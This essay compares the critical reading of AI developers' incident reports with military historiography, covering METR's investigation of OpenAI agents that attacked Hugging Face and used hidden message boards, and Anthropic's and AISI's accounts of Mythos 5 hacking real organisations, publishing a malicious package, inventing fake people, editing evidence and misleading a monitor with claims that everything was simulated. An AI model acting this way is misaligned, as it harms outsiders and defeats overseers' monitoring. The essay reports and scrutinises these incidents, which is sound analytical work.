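Marshall developed his method after the fighting on Makin, a Pacific atoll, in November 1943. Soon after a battle, he gathered a unit's survivors and took them through it from the beginning, asking each man in front of the others what he had seen and done. Rank did not count, so a private could contradict his captain. Each soldier had usually seen only a few yards of the battle, and the group could piece together what happened while the men still remembered it. But because each man heard the others before he spoke, Langlois and Seignobos would have been reluctant to count thirty men as thirty independent witnesses.

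In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall wrote that in an average infantry company only about 15 percent of the men fired their weapons at the enemy during a battle, and in the best companies about 25 percent. He said he based these figures on interviews with some 400 companies. The army changed its training in response, and Marshall later reported that more than half the men fired in Korea.

Roger Spiller, a historian at the army's staff college, looked for the evidence and reported in 1988 that he had found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that Marshall ever collected figures on who fired. John Westover, who had assisted Marshall in Europe, did not remember him asking who had fired. John Whiteclay Chambers returned to the question in 2003, drawing on the recollections of Frank Brennan, an officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews in Korea. Chambers also found no records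 that supported the percentages.

The number of interviews is doubtful too. Even at two days a company, 400 companies would have taken 800 days of continuous work, and Germany surrendered about 530 days after Marshall began interviewing on Makin. Other historians worked under him in Europe, and he may have counted their interviews as his own, but they left no figures on firing either.

None of this proves that the percentages were wrong. Some soldiers surely didn't fire, and records can disappear. But Robert Engen found some evidence against the percentages in questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war, which contained few complaints about men failing to shoot.

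Marshall, an army officer, reported that most American riflemen did not do their job. His claim went largely unchallenged for forty years, perhaps partly because it was unflattering to the army and so sounded like an admission against interest. But the failure was not his own, and the claim made his reputation. He chose the questions, ran the interviews and kept the notes, so readers had only his word for the result.

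### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of an investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI at first allowed them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for two days each time.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that on 26 June a model had first gained administrator access to the company's internal software store, which later housed the agents' message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These dates are sensible for a history of the attack, but they leave out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR's remit also didn't include checking whether a model had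 gained administrator access to the store before 26 June.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, and METR found that it had. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task looks widely for ways to cheat. The agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them.

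The omission of the first topic soon mattered. In early September, outside researchers published evidence that agents had been talking to one another on an abandoned German wiki. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the agents identified themselves as OpenAI, used the site for weeks, and may have tried to impersonate its administrators. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that their assigned tasks were ordinary, harmless web searches. If so, agents can start an unauthorized message board without being given an impossible hacking task, and ExploitGym looks less important as a cause.

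Mowshowitz says the wiki also explains where agents on the main message board got the "zz" that began their messages, a small detail in METR's report. METR had guessed that the first of them copied it from a repository called zzhacked. That guess was reasonable on the evidence METR had, but the earlier evidence fell outside the dates it covered.

Mowshowitz infers, partly from visits to the wiki by OpenAI's computers, that the company knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and kept it out of METR's investigation. Fortune (2026) is more cautious and writes of an "apparent decision not to disclose it". Several OpenAI researchers did tell METR about the wider pattern, and METR mentions in a footnote that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

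### Who chose the transcripts

For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss many agents that spent their time on other ways of cheating. METR pointed out the gaps in a draft, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

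The larger set changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened and of what the agents were collectively trying to do. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that this understanding had "shifted greatly" during the last visit. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote this as a reason for concern, since the investigators got the fuller data so late. OpenAI also deserves credit for providing that data, because it could have let the agreement end after two days. METR would then have published a weaker report, and most readers could not have told it from a strong one.

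Even with access to more transcripts, three people could not have read them. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, so even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about thirty years of full-time work. METR therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free use of its models for this, though METR took no payment. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

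Some of the model's mistakes were ordinary. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and METR did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators had trouble checking. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

### Deletions, and the next invitation

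OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others. The company also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

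METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, a protection that Edmonds's readers lacked. It stated that OpenAI had not, so a reader who trusts METR knows roughly where the gaps are.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. This is very close to what Edmonds did, with the same advantages and dangers. OpenAI's staff knew how the data had been put together and could catch errors. But a change of emphasis can make a report gentler without making any sentence false. Historians can compare Edmonds's drafts with his books, whereas METR's earlier versions remain private.

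In an unusually frank footnote, METR's investigators wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This admission deserves credit, since few readers would have discovered the problem themselves. It suggests that the risk lies more in what METR emphasized or left out than in what it stated as fact. METR also published the finding about the agents' motives even though OpenAI had given a different explanation, which supports this reading.

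Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought OpenAI's terms were the problem. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that he said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. In Fortune's later article on the wiki, he said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a crash inquiry that starts after the wreckage is gone and gives investigators only days to read the records.

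Wildeford is right about the scope, as the wiki showed. The comparison with missing wreckage is less fair, because METR had most of the record of what the agents did on the message board. OpenAI says it encrypted the main model, so a later investigator might still examine it. But METR could not, and a crash investigator would object to being unable to inspect the engine.

METR argues in its defence that it learned much more than the public would otherwise have known, and that bringing in outsiders early set a strong precedent. It also argues that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. These points are fair, and they don't conflict with Wildeford's argument that OpenAI should not have set the terms. Cotra, one of the investigators, said publicly that people shouldn't have to rely on companies to share data or bring in investigators voluntarily. Her view carries some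 weight because her work depends on such invitations.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer record with Anthropic and has reviewed the company's own reports on the risks of its models. In 2025 METR judged that Anthropic's deletions from a pilot risk report were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith, and it did not expect such a review to work if a developer was trying to game it.

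The next year Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI doing AI research. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR a draft of an internal review and five passages it had cut from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on material readers could not see.

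In both reviews, METR judged a case that Anthropic had written. In 2025 METR argued that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might consider different dangers or use a different approach. Readers would then have a second account in addition to comments on the first.

Readers of the 2026 review can't see the five passages that Anthropic cut, so they have to take METR's word for what they add, much as Marshall's readers had to take his. Unlike Marshall, METR disclosed that it was relying on evidence its readers lacked, and Anthropic could later let someone else examine that evidence.

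Some British official historians of the Second World War knew that Britain had read German ciphers but were not allowed to write about it, and the secret became widely known only in 1974. Until then, their readers could find an accurate account of a battle and still not know why a British commander had been so well informed.

### Air accident boards and stronger access

The day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal. Companies would log every incident in which an agent misbehaved and examine the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would look for the cause in training and ask whether the company's planned remedy would remove it.

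| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
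| Remove parts of the training data to test their effect | Outside the scope |

The last two would reveal the most about the cause but would also cost the most. Testing the effect of part of the training data requires training a model again without it, which could be extremely expensive for a large model. The training data is also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and few people outside the companies have the skill to search it well. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could publish the basic facts sooner.

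METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would give investigators much better evidence, but they would still need the company's consent. Wildeford draws a comparison with aviation, where investigators don't need such consent. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents under its own legal authority, decides what to examine, and can issue subpoenas. Manufacturers send engineers to help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the board writes the report. Fortune's article of 1 September called for an AI regulator with similar powers to investigate and compel companies to cooperate.

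These powers have limits, as the board found after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024. Two months later, the board's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied some of the names and records the investigators wanted. The cockpit voice recorder had also overwritten the sound of the accident. But when Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters without permission that June, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators were the ones who had to worry about losing access.

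The NTSB adopted its final report in June 2025, nearly a year and a half after the accident. That delay is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for decades. An AI developer might replace its models several times in that period, although the training methods that caused the problem could well remain in use. The NTSB usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month, which is similar to METR's suggestion of a narrower first investigation.

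American law also keeps the board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to be candid, but people harmed by an accident have to prove its cause again in court. A board investigating AI accidents under the same rule would probably hear more from engineers and face more complaints from victims.

A government board would have its own problems. It would need to hire from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to, and politicians could pressure it. Jackson and Ford, who are very critical of the present arrangement, acknowledge that government control could go wrong in many ways and that nobody yet agrees on what outside monitoring should look like.

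Air accident boards also have the advantage that people notice when an aircraft crashes, which no law could give an AI board. Agents used the German wiki for weeks, and the public heard about it only because outside researchers found the messages. Because a board can't investigate an incident it doesn't know about, Mowshowitz wants the law to require companies to disclose rogue activity by their agents.

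## Judging a report when there is no second source

Outside investigators never examine most of what AI developers disclose. Historians also lack a second source for most ancient battles, so they rely on internal criticism, which means judging a document by its own contents. This can show which statements go beyond the evidence for them.

METR has sometimes worked this way too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, so the reviewers could test the company's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It removed nothing, but readers see only the reviews a company has allowed, so they can't tell whether it has blocked others.

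Any careful reader can take the same steps:

1. Ask which way the writer's interest pushes, and whether it might push both ways.
2. Separate what the writer observed from what the writer inferred.
3. Compare the summary with the body.
4. List what a full account would contain, and look for what is missing.
5. Weigh the admissions, including small ones that may win belief for larger claims.

### Which way the interest pushes

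A company nearly always wants a high benchmark score. It is harder to guess what the company wants the rest of its report to show, because it often has reasons to want opposite results.

| Subject of the report | Reason to exaggerate it | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Attracts customers and investors | A very high score on some tests may bring extra safety duties |
| Dangerous-ability test | Suggests a powerful model and helps to sell defensive tools | Crossing a danger threshold can delay a launch or require costly safeguards |
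| Severity of an incident | Shows what the model can do, and supports rules that would bind rivals too | Lawsuits, regulators and lost customers |
| Novelty of an incident | Nobody could have foreseen it | The company already understands a familiar fault |
| Quality of monitoring | Reassures customers and regulators | Weak monitoring sounds easier to fix than a badly behaved model |

Results that fall just short of a threshold need the closest reading, because a small change in judgement can have large practical consequences. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its July models had not crossed an early warning threshold for AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

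Some readers suspect the opposite motive. When Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems, Constellation Research asked in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether this was a real worry or marketing. Chirag Mehta, an analyst there, joked that Anthropic was boasting about beating OpenAI by hacking three.

George McClellan, who commanded the main Union army early in the American Civil War, also stood to benefit from alarming reports. In October 1861 his intelligence chief, the detective Allan Pinkerton, put Confederate forces in Virginia at 98,400. Weeks later McClellan told the secretary of war that all his information indicated at least 150,000. The Confederates facing him near Washington probably had fewer than 50,000. The following June, outside Richmond, he reported that the enemy was said to have 200,000 men, more than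 twice the real number, and added that he would not be responsible if a disaster followed.

A report can benefit the person who makes it even when it looks like unwelcome news, which readers tend to believe. McClellan's reports of a huge enemy gave him a reason to demand reinforcements and delay attacking, and they would excuse a defeat or make a victory more glorious. He may well have believed his numbers, since he fought as cautiously as if they were true. The reports also hurt him in the end, because President Lincoln lost patience with the delays and removed him. A developer who announces a frighteningly capable model could likewise be sincere, gain from the announcement and be hurt by it later.

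### From the evidence to the headline

A gunner who sees a fighter fall away and reports it destroyed is reporting a conclusion, not what he saw. Similarly, a developer observes what a model did and wrote, but infers what it believed or how it would behave elsewhere. The observations and inferences in a single report can differ a lot in quality. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. It disagreed most about how far to trust tests of a model that may realize it is being tested.

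Inferences tend to appear in the summary, where most readers stop, so an unfavourable result on page 150 does less damage. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked for this pattern in the system card for two of Anthropic's models. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

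The card includes test results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. According to Simula, these show that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Simula also found that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious text that changes a model's instructions) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic had disclosed all this, but without drawing attention to it and beneath a reassuring headline. Simula called this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did.

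The card contains part of a reply. In its summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, at withstanding malicious attacks. On coding and computer-use tests, it did worse than one of them and better than the other. It also got the best result yet on an outside company's prompt-injection benchmark. The finding on safety research remains, and it is more serious, although the sevenfold increase could be from 1 percent to 7 or from 10 percent to 70.

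Simula also saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data. But it noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details of those leaks and had added a safeguard that makes the model worse at some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

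### Anthropic's four incidents

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames operations more than the models. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it wrote that they therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations.

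On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a company blog post, points out that the two accounts contradict each other. In the new one, Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Customers are more likely to forgive a contractor's open connection than a fault in the product they pay for, so Anthropic deserves credit for moving the blame towards itself.

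**The judgement of recklessness.** In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all security companies' scanners. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database.

Anthropic observed what Mythos 5 did and what it wrote while doing it. In July the company treated what the model wrote about being in a simulation as what it really believed, and in September it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. "Recklessness" is also an inference, but experiments support it. Researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package and changed what it had just seen. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target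 might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated one.

Researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this at only 1 percent of its steps.

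These experiments have weaknesses, since the reruns only imitated the original surroundings and Anthropic relied on AI models to classify most of the answers. But the judgement does not depend on settling what Mythos 5 believed, because someone who is unsure whether a gun is loaded is reckless to fire it at a person. The case against Opus 4.7 is simpler, because it recognized that its target was a real company, and it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

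In July Anthropic reported that its newest model, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. The company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but when researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic writes in the report's introduction that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Later it writes that it found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. The later wording is more accurate, because failing to find concealment doesn't prove there was none.

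In an experiment described in the body of the report, researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many places and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of ordinary answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the reply as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect small, but takes it to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. This does not contradict the report's opening sentence on concealment, because giving a guarded answer is different from destroying evidence. But someone who read only that sentence would think the model more open than it was.

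Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead monitors as well. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, also an AI model, would have flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in this incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic published both figures, but it gives no such figure for its new live monitors, which it says catch these behaviours reliably. Its most reassuring claim about monitoring therefore comes with the least evidence.

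The introduction also reports that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, take harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for the newer models. But a chart further down shows rates of 21, 22 and 27 percent for three older models. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, the worst of the group, but no better than these older ones. Anthropic warns that the test can't rank models precisely, and the newest models clearly did best in another simulation, about escaping from a sandbox.

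First listing what a full account would contain helps a reader find what a report leaves out. For incidents like these, a full account would include how the company searched, every case it found, the instructions it gave the models, the complete transcripts and the harm to outsiders.

Anthropic reports its search well. Its first scan missed the fourth incident, so it ran a wider one over roughly 481 million transcripts and explained how. But it says only that it found no other case of "similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. It published the Mythos 5 transcript but not those from the other three incidents. In July it had said that it was protecting the organizations affected. It also had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth as the others.

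The assessment's largest omission, which Anthropic itself disclosed in parentheses, is an incident that AISI had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic promised to examine it later. The findings of no concealment and no coordination between agents therefore cover only four incidents in exercises that one contractor built, and are weak evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves in general.

Anthropic's most damaging admission is about how it trained Mythos 5. It trained two versions, and only one was trained on exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. The admission makes the company look as though it traded some safety for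 convenience, so readers have good reason to believe it.

Anthropic argues that current training methods can probably fix these failures. This makes the admission useful to the company too, because customers worry less about a fault with a known remedy. Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5 trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This result supports the argument, but the experiment used a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic had removed, and the company found no definite root cause.

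A small admission harms a developer less than a large one and can make a whole document look careful. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two details in its assessment. PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Neither correction makes the finding on concealment more believable, but both errors had made the company look worse, which suggests they came from haste more than bias.

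### The incident Anthropic left out

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, provides a second source for testing these judgements. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

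In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

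Anthropic's statements about concealment and coordination may still be true of its four incidents, but AISI's case shows that they do not hold more widely. A reader who noticed the exclusion would have been right to apply them only to those four. This was an easy test, though, because AISI's report had been public for five weeks and Anthropic mentioned it. Internal criticism of Anthropic's text could show that the statements were narrow, but it could not have revealed the invented people.

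The judgement of recklessness held up better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They worked for AISI and started from a different incident, so their agreement with Anthropic gives that judgement substantial support.

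AISI had its own reputation to protect. It reported containing the incident within about an hour of discovery, and mentioned only further down that the behaviour had begun three days earlier. But it conceded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

Anthropic kept its promise on 23 October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports unauthorized actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The September exclusion therefore looks like a six-week delay, not an attempt to bury the case, although people who read only the September assessment may never have seen the later one.

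AISI (2026) published its own analysis the same day. Both organizations found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about why (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Anthropic's explanation needs more scrutiny because it sells the newer models, but AISI's doubt does not show that explanation is wrong. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods, but does not seem to have published its findings yet.

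### Too much suspicion

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a fault in Mythos 5 as "motivated reasoning". Nine days later the company was calling it "biased reasoning", which sounds milder because a bias needs no motive. The new term fits the evidence better, since Anthropic had found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though a suspicious reader might still attribute the change to public relations.

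Denis Winter took suspicion much further in *Haig's Command* (1991). He claimed that Field Marshal Haig had rewritten his First World War diary to flatter himself, and that officials had purged and falsified the records in Britain. Winter therefore looked for copies abroad, especially in Australia, which was sensible because British officials did not control the archives there.

Other historians then checked Winter's work. Jeffrey Grey, an Australian military historian, reported misquotations and other serious errors in Winter's use of documents. Gary Sheffield and John Bourne, who edited Haig's diaries for publication in 2005, compared the handwritten original with the later typed version and found that most of the changes were minor. Winter's suspicion did have some basis, but only in the account of one important episode, which is far from showing that the archive was falsified. Elizabeth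 Greenhalgh argued in 2004 that the typed version gives Haig too much credit for the appointment of Ferdinand Foch as Allied commander in March 1918.

If a reader takes a missing document as proof that somebody removed it, and a surviving one as proof that somebody planted it, no evidence could clear the writer. The table of interests can lead to the same mistake. It lists reasons for developers to exaggerate every kind of result and reasons to play it down, so a determined sceptic could dismiss an alarming report as advertising and a mild one as a cover-up. A writer's interest helps a reader decide what to check, but it does not make any statement false. An omission counts against the writer only if the writer had the information and readers needed it, and it counts for less if the writer acknowledged the omission.

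Critics need checking too, because a critic who finds a scandal gets more attention than one who finds a careful report with two weak sentences. Winter's accusation depended on his quotations, and Simula's remark about prompt injection reads differently next to the card's own summary.

### Whether criticism punishes candour

Critics get most of their material from companies that publish their own failures. If every admission brings a hostile headline, other companies may decide to say nothing about their own. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry about their report on OpenAI. People could joke about Anthropic's three break-ins only because the company had searched 141,006 test runs for incidents and published what it found. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

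However, Anthropic did not publish less afterwards. Its September and October reports were longer and more critical of its own models than its July report. It had also begun its search because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so one company's candour seems to have encouraged another's. This is weak evidence against the argument, since it covers one company over three months, during which a government institute published a damaging report on the same model, and nobody can count the reports that other companies decided not to write.

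Going easy on candid reports can also mislead readers. In July Anthropic was unusually open about what its models had done but gave an explanation that it later withdrew. A reader who accepted the whole report to reward its openness would have accepted the bad explanation too.

Critics can limit the harm by objecting to the specific sentence that goes too far while crediting the facts outsiders could not have found. They can also put more pressure on companies that have disclosed nothing, starting by asking whether and how those companies have searched their own transcripts. Broader legal duties to disclose would help more than gentler criticism, because a company would then have to report an incident regardless of how it expected readers to react.
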